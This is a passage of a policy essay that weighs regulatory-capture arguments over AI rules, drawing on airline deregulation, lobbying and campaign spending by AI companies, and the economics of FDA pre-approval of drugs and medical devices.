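The critics' best evidence comes from American aviation. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Michael Levine, a former attorney at the board, wrote in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) that the airlines had lobbied for a regulator of their own and that a lawyer for their trade association had drafted the law.

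Air travel grew more than a hundredfold over the next 38 years, but the board did not license a single new airline for long-haul domestic service. An established airline that wanted to enter another's route had to show that it would not harm the airline already there. As a result, one airline effectively had a monopoly on 23 of the 100 largest routes in 1958, and two airlines shared another 57, according to Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*

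In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly passengers from coast to coast for $79. The Civil Aeronautics Board gave the application a low priority, then dismissed it under a rule for applications that had gone three years without a hearing. By the time Levine wrote, World had applied again at $89, compared with an ordinary fare of $174.

The board had no power over flights within a single state. California and Texas were large enough to support airlines that never left them, which gave economists something they rarely get, the same service under two sets of rules. Levine reported these fares in 1976:

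| Route | Fare set by the board | Fare on airlines flying only within the state |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles to San Francisco | $44 | $22.50 |
| Dallas to San Antonio | $37 | $25 in working hours, $15 on nights and weekends |

William Jordan's *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (1975) found that over 12 years the California airlines filled 71.2% of their seats, against 59.1% of coach seats on the large national airlines. California may have been a special case, because it had several big cities a short flight apart, but Jordan compared timetables on the same busy routes and concluded that the California airlines had matched their flights to demand more closely. Reason's *Trends* (1973) reports his estimate, based on a small number of routes, that interstate fares in 1965 would have been between 32% and 47% lower without the board.

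Yet the airlines mostly did not earn high profits. The board controlled fares but had little control over quality, so airlines competed by flying newer aircraft more often with more empty seats. Jordan found that aircraft makers and airline workers took much of the gain. Labour made up 45.7% of operating costs at the big national airlines in 1973, while wages and executive salaries made up only 26.1% of total costs at Air California the following year. The figures are not strictly comparable, and Air California was a young company with few senior staff, but Jordan thought the difference was too big to be explained by such factors. Workers at a protected airline could ask for more because no cheaper rival could enter and take the business. A regulator can thus keep prices high for decades without making the industry very profitable.

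Congress ended the board's control of fares and routes in 1978 and later closed it. The American economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1995 that fares were about a fifth lower than they would have been under continued regulation. Any such estimate depends on a guess about what the board would have done, and fares per mile had already been falling before 1978 as aircraft improved. The change also hurt people. Pan Am and Eastern, two large older airlines, went out of business in 1991, and many new airlines failed sooner. Kleit (1991), in *Competition without Apology*, discusses evidence that passengers pay too much at airports where one airline dominates, although he sees no fundamental flaw in deregulation. The Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation* claims that the public gained "by every reliable measure", which is too strong. But Borenstein and Rose, who give full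 weight to the volatile profits, dominant airlines and congested airports, still find "little reason to second-guess airline deregulation".

Libertarians can fairly cite this case, but it supports less than they sometimes suggest. The board regulated fares and routes, while a separate body, now the FAA, regulated safety, and Congress kept that body. Advocates of AI regulation mostly want something like the FAA, so the evidence from airline fares counts against only part of their proposals. That evidence is most relevant to licensing, because a safety licence can also keep competitors out.

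Airline deregulation is awkward for Stigler's theory too, since an industry that had captured its regulator should not have lost its protection. Levine had predicted in 1976 that the airlines, their suppliers and their friends in Congress would block deregulation. In *Revisionism Revised?* (1981), he suggested that bad regulation might be a mistake that democracies can correct rather than something they inevitably produce. Yandle's explanation is less hopeful. He thinks higher fuel prices, new aircraft and shifts in population had made the old rules less valuable to the airlines, though he also credits the researchers who publicised the costs.

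### How much evidence is enough?

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. They would require an accuser to define the public interest in falsifiable terms and show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interests. The accuser would also have to show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Showing that companies had a motive or benefited would not be sufficient.

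Stigler had recommended almost the opposite, inferring a law's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every policy moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Historians have often blamed established radio stations for the government's refusal in 1927 to open more of the airwaves to broadcasting. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

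Even the airline board falls slightly short of this standard. Carpenter and Moss say it probably comes closer than any other American case, but that proof of the industry's intent and effect is still hard to find. A trade association's lawyer drafting the law is good evidence about 1938, but it doesn't explain why officials kept refusing new airlines for 40 years. They may have sincerely feared instability. Judging the board also requires some measure of the public interest, and Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed are one possible guide. But Congress had told the board to promote the airlines, so by that measure the board was largely doing its job, and if there was capture, much of it took place in Congress.

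This is a sensible standard for historians but probably too strict for legislators. Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. Legislators can repeal a rule on evidence of harm alone, without the evidence of a company's conduct that they would need to accuse it of capturing its regulator. A passenger who pays $44 for a $22.50 flight has a good reason to want the rule changed, whatever its purpose.

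Researchers have not established how often regulators are captured. In 2006, Dal Bó called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter, in the *Conclusion* to their book, thought this was still broadly true eight years later, though becoming less so. Stigler's claim that regulation serves the industry "as a rule" therefore goes well beyond anything he or his successors have measured.

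### Abolish the regulator or repair it?

Critics who cite capture often go straight to the conclusion that the regulator should not exist. Carpenter and Moss object that this follows only when capture has done more harm than the regulation does good, which they call strong capture. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safety rule prevents $10 billion of damage a year and costs $6 billion to follow. If industry influence weakens the rule so that it prevents $3 billion less damage, the public still gains:

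$10 billion − $6 billion − $3 billion = $1 billion

This is weak capture, and abolishing the rule would make the public $1 billion a year worse off. If the influence cost $5 billion instead, the rule would do net harm, and the government should replace or repeal it. On most estimates, the airline board's control of fares and routes did net harm. Moss and Carpenter suspect such cases are rare, but they base this on a limited set of case studies.

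Weak capture calls for a better regulator. The studies in their book support giving agencies their own experts, bringing in consumer groups, appointing staff to argue against the prevailing view and letting courts strike down decisions that lack evidence. Press coverage also seems to help, since mine inspectors enforced the rules more aggressively after well-publicised disasters. Several of these measures would also restrain an official who wanted to punish a company. The government's framework for testing frontier models is poorly designed to prevent either problem, because it is unpublished and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating a developer too harshly or too leniently.

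Companies can also capture policy to weaken it. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it is now probably more common than the kind Stigler described. It is easier to organise, because every firm in an industry can agree on lower costs, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others. Their examples of weakened rules include federal bank regulators' decision, in the 1990s and early 2000s, to override state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised. A federal override of state AI laws might be the same kind of capture if the companies lobbying for it obtained it at the public's expense. But capture needs the same proof in deregulation as in regulation, and a company's gain from a repeal is no better evidence of it than a gain from a rule. Carpenter and Moss add that repeal by an elected legislature is less likely to be capture than an agency's quiet failure to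 enforce the law.

A libertarian can reply that a weakened regulator may be worse than none, because people relax when they believe that somebody is checking. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US Attorney General, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, though it records only one lawyer's opinion of the commission and his expectations for it.

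## Who is trying to shape AI rules to their own advantage?

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the federal government to regulate their industry. OpenAI's president and several large AI investors have also paid for campaigns against regulation. Stigler would have predicted the requests, but Carpenter and Moss's concept of corrosive capture describes the campaigns better. People on each side of the dispute tend to cite only the requests or only the campaigns, whichever supports their view.

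### The companies that asked for controls

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, accepts that Altman was sincere about the risks but says economists were less surprised than most people by his request. He quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who said that utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

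OpenAI later stopped asking for licensing. It publicly opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Even before the 2023 hearing, the company had urged European officials not to treat its GPT-3 model as high-risk, according to documents obtained by Time magazine. If OpenAI had wanted licensing as a barrier against competitors, it would probably have been more consistent.

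Anthropic's request is more recent and more detailed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, proposes compulsory testing for every model above a threshold of computing power. Testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. This power would cover only those four dangers and would come with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though the essay doesn't describe that protection in detail.

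Amodei used to favor lighter regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules, and he cites Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information they need. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. Amodei now thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's own models has made the danger clear.

Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, a slightly awkward choice because the agency relies on Boeing's own staff. He would also accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects. If developers chose and paid those testers, a strict tester could lose business to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies competed for banks' business in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis.

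### Sacks's accusation

Out of Control quotes David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a rush of state laws that he says is hurting start-ups. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026. Americans queue at the DMV for driving licences, and Sacks predicts that AI models will queue for approval in a similar way.

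Anthropic answered the first round of criticism in October 2025 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei cited SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. It also says that tens of thousands of start-ups are its customers and that it would gain nothing by hurting them. In August, Amodei added that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading developers, including itself, and leave smaller competitors better off.

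The customer argument is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic could want many start-ups as customers building apps on Claude but few as competitors training rivals to it. The exemption is a better answer, because a law can't directly burden a company it doesn't cover.

Sacks is partly right about the state laws. Amodei writes in his own essay that Anthropic helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois. But state politicians also had their own reasons. In Utah, the White House pressed Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill, and he later won a state Senate race while attacking the technology industry's campaign money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

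Out of Control goes further than Sacks and suggests that the June shutdown may have helped Anthropic by setting a precedent for the licensing the company wants. This seems doubtful. The order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market, and Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, reportedly prompted it. An order without published reasons is also close to the opposite of what Amodei had proposed two days earlier.

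Carpenter and Moss would require proof that Anthropic meant to move policy away from the public interest, and nobody has produced any. The company's founders promised from the start to be more cautious than their rivals, and its early investors included the safety movement's most influential donors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Anthropic could be sincere about safety and also act out of self-interest, which would make it both the Baptist and the bootlegger in Yandle's terms.

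### Would the proposed rules protect incumbents?

A revenue threshold protects the smallest companies, but it moves the problem to those that have just outgrown it. Suppose that complying with a testing law costs $20 million a year, whatever the company's size. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in August, according to a report that Kahn cites. As a share of revenue, the law would cost:

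- **A company just over the threshold:** $20 million ÷ $500 million = 4%
- **Anthropic:** $20 million ÷ $65 billion = about 0.03%

The burden on the smaller company is 130 times as heavy. If it makes a profit of 10% on its sales, complying with the law takes two-fifths of that profit, which might persuade its owners to sell to a larger rival. The $20 million is an invented figure, and the real cost would depend on what the testers ask for. Computing is also a much larger barrier than compliance, which would add 2% to the bill of a company that spends $1 billion on training its next model. Amodei similarly says that the need for computing already tends to concentrate the industry.

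The choice of threshold greatly affects newcomers. Amodei's June essay proposes a threshold based on computing power, so a well-funded start-up would need approval for its first frontier model before earning anything from it. The House kill-switch bill uses a revenue test, which would exempt the same start-up at first. On this point, the bill that libertarians attack most would burden new competitors less than the proposal in Anthropic's essay.

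Lyons adds that companies that must meet one official standard tend to make their products alike, so they have fewer ways to compete. No threshold removes this problem. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. But restaurants don't wait for an official to approve each new dish, whereas Amodei's proposal would have testers examine each new model above the threshold.

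The rules could also favour companies that sell access to a model over companies that publish its weights. Since nobody can recall published weights, a careful official would demand more proof before allowing their release. Sacks says that Anthropic wants to eliminate open competitors. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for published weights while dealing with their particular risks, and those risks are real whether or not Anthropic profits from the rules. Still, the charge of regulatory capture seems strongest here, since neither a revenue exemption nor a computing threshold would help an open developer at the frontier. The charge can be tested against the text of any future bill.

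Large companies also know more officials. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress. Access helps most when the rules are vague or secret, because a company that can call the right official learns what they mean. The government's unpublished framework for testing models is therefore more useful to incumbents than a published law with the same content would be.

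Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, the policy that most plainly shields it from competition, but critics seldom mention this. The controls make computing power scarcer for Chinese developers, who compete with all American developers. Anthropic cites national security and says it has given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies that Chinese firms control. Many people with no stake in Anthropic also support the controls, so the company's gain from them doesn't prove regulatory capture.

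### Who pays for the Kill Switch Act's supporters?

Some opponents of the House kill-switch bill say its supporters form a "fake movement". thenote.app's *The Manufactured 'Bipartisan' Push For An AI Kill Switch*, a summary of a longer article, says most of the five supporting groups trace back to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It calls Coefficient a primary funder of three of them: the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI.

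Open Philanthropy's own pages support part of this. It recommended a grant of $3 million over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and another of $3 million to the Center for Responsible Innovation. If the two organisations are affiliated, as their names suggest, the total is $6 million.

The claim about the Future of Life Institute is wrong on the available figures. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* records a grant of $100,000 in 2016, and EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* puts the funder's total support at $1.9 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who made a major gift in 2021, and it takes no money from AI companies. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, so Open Philanthropy's known total support would have covered about two weeks of that spending.

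The summary lists no grant or amount for the Alliance for Secure AI, and it doesn't list Coefficient as a primary funder of the other two supporters, ControlAI and the AI Policy Network. But grant pages can understate a funder's influence. Coefficient Giving says that its policy work typically involves advising other donors, and that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source.

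Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and Tallinn is one of the Future of Life Institute's five directors. Legislators should know this before treating the groups' endorsements as independent of the industry. But Anthropic would not necessarily gain from the bill, which would expose it to fines of up to $20 million a day. The summary's claim that the bill would burden start-ups does not account for the $500 million revenue test, although the Secretary could later lower that figure.

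### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the first three months of 2026, 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent about $20 million on lobbying of all kinds, according to a review of federal filings in Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

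The AI developers spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both records (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's six-month total of more than $3.5 million already exceeded its total for 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

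These totals don't show whether a company lobbied for or against regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and some of that work presumably sought more regulation. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The companies' combined total therefore doesn't measure spending against regulation.

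Campaign money is easier to sort, because the two main networks of super PACs state their aims. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The table combines figures from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

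| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Large donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

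Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the state laws that Anthropic supported. He ran for Congress in 2026 and became the main target of both networks. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent on his race, about two-fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries. Counts differ, and Earle puts the spending by groups linked to Anthropic at $10 million.

Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's gift on elections. Earle says the nonprofit gave $3 million to a committee supporting Bores. Both can be true if the $3 million came from other donors. But a restricted gift still helps the nonprofit spend on campaigns, because it pays for other work and leaves the rest of the budget free.

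By late June, groups that favoured stronger safety rules had slightly outspent their opponents, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to figures from Transformer that Fortune (2026) published. One large developer helped to finance the groups favouring stronger rules, which gives libertarians some support. But Leading the Future had more to spend, having raised $125 million with its affiliates in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026).

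Neither side got much for its money. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and in November most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost too. The $8 million spent against Bores may still have frightened some legislators into leaving AI alone, though nobody has measured how many AI bills they dropped for that reason. Sledge traces this tactic to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished unfriendly candidates in 2024.

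### The campaign against state laws

Leading the Future most wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Technology lobbyists and the Trump administration then tried to put a similar ban into a defence bill, according to UnHerd (2025). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

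Companies have sometimes been friendlier to those laws in public than their allies have. In a letter opposing the ban, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) noted that Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 and that OpenAI was "pleased" with the bill's path toward federal rules. By then, OpenAI's president was a main donor to a group that wanted to override such laws. The AI newsletter Obsolete reports that some OpenAI employees insisted the group did not speak for the company. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely take the group's demands to be OpenAI's.

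There is a good-faith case for preemption, because complying with 50 different state laws is harder for a small company than for a large one with lawyers in every state. Anthropic prefers a uniform federal standard, but it opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws because Congress had offered nothing to replace them. Whether a company supports preemption without a federal replacement helps to show if it wants uniform rules or no rules at all.

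### Which kind of capture?

In the best-known academic study of the question, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

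Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten described academic capture, in which researchers depend on the industry's money or computing resources, and nine described companies' control over the information officials receive. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence over the press. Most of these channels do not appear in lobbying reports.

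The study shows what informed people suspected, but not how often the companies succeeded. Agenda-setting's 15 mentions don't make it a stronger channel of influence than one with seven mentions. A different group of 17 interviewees, with more economists from free-market institutes, might have worried more about licensing. The interviews also took place before the campaign spending of 2026.

Events since then are mostly consistent with the experts' view. The clearest case of industry influence on a federal rule in 2026 is the June executive order, which gave the government up to 30 days with a new model after industry leaders had objected to 90. Carpenter and Moss would still ask whether 90 days would have served the public better. Nobody has shown that it would, so the order is a good example of successful lobbying but only a possible example of capture.

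In the older kind of capture, companies obtain rules that keep others out. The evidence for it here is mainly that companies have requested such rules. Congress has passed no licensing law, and the state laws that Anthropic supported have exemptions or are aimed at the largest developers. Lawmakers who suspect Anthropic of trying to keep out rivals can point to an obvious motive. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle quotes, says that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Carpenter and Moss would not accept that motive alone as sufficient evidence of capture.

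Companies can also profit from the state without any regulation of AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, says the federal government has made exclusive deals with the biggest firms over procurement and land for data centers. Such deals would be close to the cash and favors on Stigler's list, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute opposes them for that reason.

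The two industry camps could still compromise. Leading the Future wants a national law that overrides state laws, and Anthropic wants national testing before release. A law that did both, and let officials and a few developers settle the details of the test in private, would remove the state rules and make it harder for new developers to enter the market.

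## What has approval before sale done to medicines and medical devices?

Medicines already go through the kind of government testing before release that Anthropic wants for AI. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and he compared it to the FDA's review of drugs (Castro, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*). The White House soon softened its position, and the June executive order asked only for voluntary testing. By then critics had made the FDA their main example of how such approval goes wrong. Economists have studied the agency for more than 50 years, and their results support the critics on some points and contradict them on others.

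### Two ways to be wrong

An official who reviews a new drug can approve one that harms people, or delay one that would have helped them. Suppose a heart drug would save 2,000 lives a year. Another year of tests has a 5% chance of revealing a side effect that would otherwise kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed it. The tests would save an expected:

5% × 10,000 = 500 lives

If the official waits, 2,000 people will die of heart disease, so the official should approve the drug now. But if the side effect turns out to be real, everyone will know who signed the approval, while few relatives of the people who die during a delay will ever learn that a drug could have helped.

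Critics therefore expect regulators to be too cautious. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) quotes Henry Miller and David Henderson of the Hoover Institution, who wrote in 2007 that a regulator unfamiliar with a new technology tends to demand unnecessary tests "to provide himself with cover". The Mercatus Center's *Maze of FDA Regulations Slows Medical Innovation to a Crawl* points out that nobody will ever know which devices inventors abandoned because approval would have cost too much.

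Patients do blame officials for delay when they know that a treatment exists. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up. A delayed AI model would have a powerful advocate in its developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, complained publicly about the limited release of GPT-5.6. Officials may therefore feel less pressure to be cautious about a famous AI model than about an obscure drug, though a start-up that gives up before it builds anything would still go unnoticed.

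### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

From 1938, an American company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 children whose mothers took it while pregnant. It never went on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the applicant for better evidence, though the applicant gave it to some American doctors for experimental use.

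Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also removed the 180-day limit and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

Thalidomide is the strongest single case for approval before sale, since the kind of delay that libertarians deplore spared thousands of American children from birth defects. But Kelsey held up the drug under the law in force before 1962, which did not require proof of effectiveness. Such a requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, because it worked as a sedative. The disaster supports safety review and control of experiments much more clearly than it supports the effectiveness requirement, the most expensive part of the 1962 law.

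Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what the amendments had cost. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with new active ingredients from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, Peltzman built a simple model from the years 1948 to 1962. In the model, companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, which depends mainly on how many prescriptions doctors write, and each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between that number and what they already have. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962:

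41 predicted − 16 actual = 25 missing drugs a year

A comparison with Britain suggested the same thing. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but 48% fewer in 1966–71.

Peltzman then weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He concluded that the law had harmed consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs. Milton Friedman presented the findings in a 1973 Newsweek column, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), and libertarians have cited them ever since. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the policy community's response to such studies as "exceedingly chilly".

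The amendments very probably reduced the number of new drugs, but nobody can say precisely by how much, and Peltzman's well-known estimate of 25 a year is shaky. The number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. Peltzman attributes that fall to ordinary market conditions, and his model predicts a recovery, but the model is based on only 15 years of data. If the number would not have recovered, the amendments prevented about 11 new drugs a year, less than half his estimate. Drug research also became less productive in Britain in the 1960s, though the decline was smaller than in the United States.

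Valuing the missing drugs is harder still. Peltzman relied mainly on what buyers were willing to pay, but Congress had acted because doctors believed exaggerated advertising and didn't pay for the drugs they prescribed. He also checked his results against expert ratings of drugs and reached the same conclusion. But the FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed about 3,400 products approved under the old law, and the FDA eventually judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. This shows that Congress had found a real problem, though it doesn't refute Peltzman, since people may have spent little on those products.

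His paper also leaves out the law's effects on safety. Because it compares a strict form of approval with a milder one, it can't show what would happen if companies needed no approval at all.

Small companies seem to have suffered more of the loss, whatever its size. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms as regulation raised its cost and risk. Critics of AI licensing expect it to have the same effect.

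### Paying for faster reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines on its reviews. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and market withdrawals to estimate the effects of faster drug review. They estimate that faster access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, which they describe as equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimate that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to unsafe drugs. They call this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every safety withdrawal to faster review and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

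The estimate of life-years saved is less reliable than it sounds, because it comes from converting money into years, apparently at $100,000 per year of life. Between $7 billion and $11 billion of that money was extra profit for drug companies. If we count only the gain to consumers, the benefit falls to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years. This is still more than the estimated harm, but not much more at the low end. The estimate of harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale despite causing injuries.

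Deadlines may have made those injuries more common. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, studied drug approvals between 1993 and 2004 with colleagues at Harvard. The FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Drugs approved in those two months went on to have more safety problems. One was Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. CTV News reported that the FDA disputed the findings, saying its own statistics showed too small a difference in withdrawals to be significant, but that the researchers rechecked their work and stood by it. Difficult applications may also take longer to review, which would explain part of the pattern.

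Libertarians can cite the user-fee reform as evidence that delay causes deaths. But Congress reduced the delay by giving the regulator more money and staff, so the reform is equally good evidence for a well-funded regulator. The accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 can also support either side. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the Chicago economist Casey Mulligan, finds that it brought "unprecedented net benefits", but the FDA still required large trials.

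Critics also read too much into the number of new drugs approved. The Washington Examiner article criticizes the FDA for approving only 46 in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although companies were testing far more candidates. More candidates don't guarantee more good drugs, and 46 is slightly above the yearly average before the 1962 law. But companies now spend vastly more on research to get that many.

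### Going first

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the next company. Stern's rough estimate is that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, probably because they could least afford the wait.

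Officials' need for time to understand a new technology explains little of the delay. Stern's doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses. The FDA approved the first one in 1984. From 1997 it put some newer designs, such as those with two electrodes in the heart, into new product categories. The first device in each new category still took longer to approve, even though the agency had understood defibrillators for years.

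Not knowing what the FDA wanted in an application apparently slowed companies down. Once the agency published objective guidelines, later approvals went faster. The study covers only devices that won approval, so it leaves out companies that gave up. It is still relevant to the federal framework for testing AI models, which is unpublished. Stern's evidence suggests that officials could shorten delays by publishing what they test for, without relaxing any standard.

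### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules?

The best evidence for the critics comes from Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, which studies devices that the FDA moved to lighter regulation. The FDA sorts devices into three classes:

- **Class III** devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence. In a survey of mostly young firms, this cost an average of $75 million.
- **Class II** devices usually need only show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The same survey put the average cost at $24 million.
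- **Class I** devices generally require only that the company register its facility.

Rogers examines moves from Class III to Class II, such as soft contact lenses, separately from moves from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. Simply comparing the years before and after a move would be misleading, because patents on most devices were rising anyway. The study therefore subtracts the change in similar devices that stayed in the same class. Suppose companies filed 8 patents a year on a device before its move and 24 afterwards, while patents on similar devices rose from 8 to 10. The estimated effect would be:

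(24 − 8) − (10 − 8) = 14 extra patents a year

This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. Rogers compares the moved devices with devices that had similar past figures, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA moved only later. All three comparisons give broadly similar results, and the groups had followed similar trends for a decade before the moves. Companies also had trouble predicting when a move would come. The decision on contact lenses took nearly ten years to take effect, and many moves to Class I depended on a cutoff for past injuries that the FDA had not disclosed.

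| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up about 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% in FDA applications | Up 72% in patent data |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change, possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71%, deaths probably down too |

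Some of these percentages start from very low numbers. The 600% increase in new firms means that a typical device type went from one new company a decade to about seven a decade. The fall in prices is also uncertain, because it depends on how devices are matched to medical procedures. Rogers used an AI model for the matching, and the fall was only about 13% when human coders did it. But for devices leaving Class III, the gains in innovation are large by every measure. Submissions of new devices rose about 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA delays and about 50% among those with the most, which is some of the strongest evidence that approval protects established companies.

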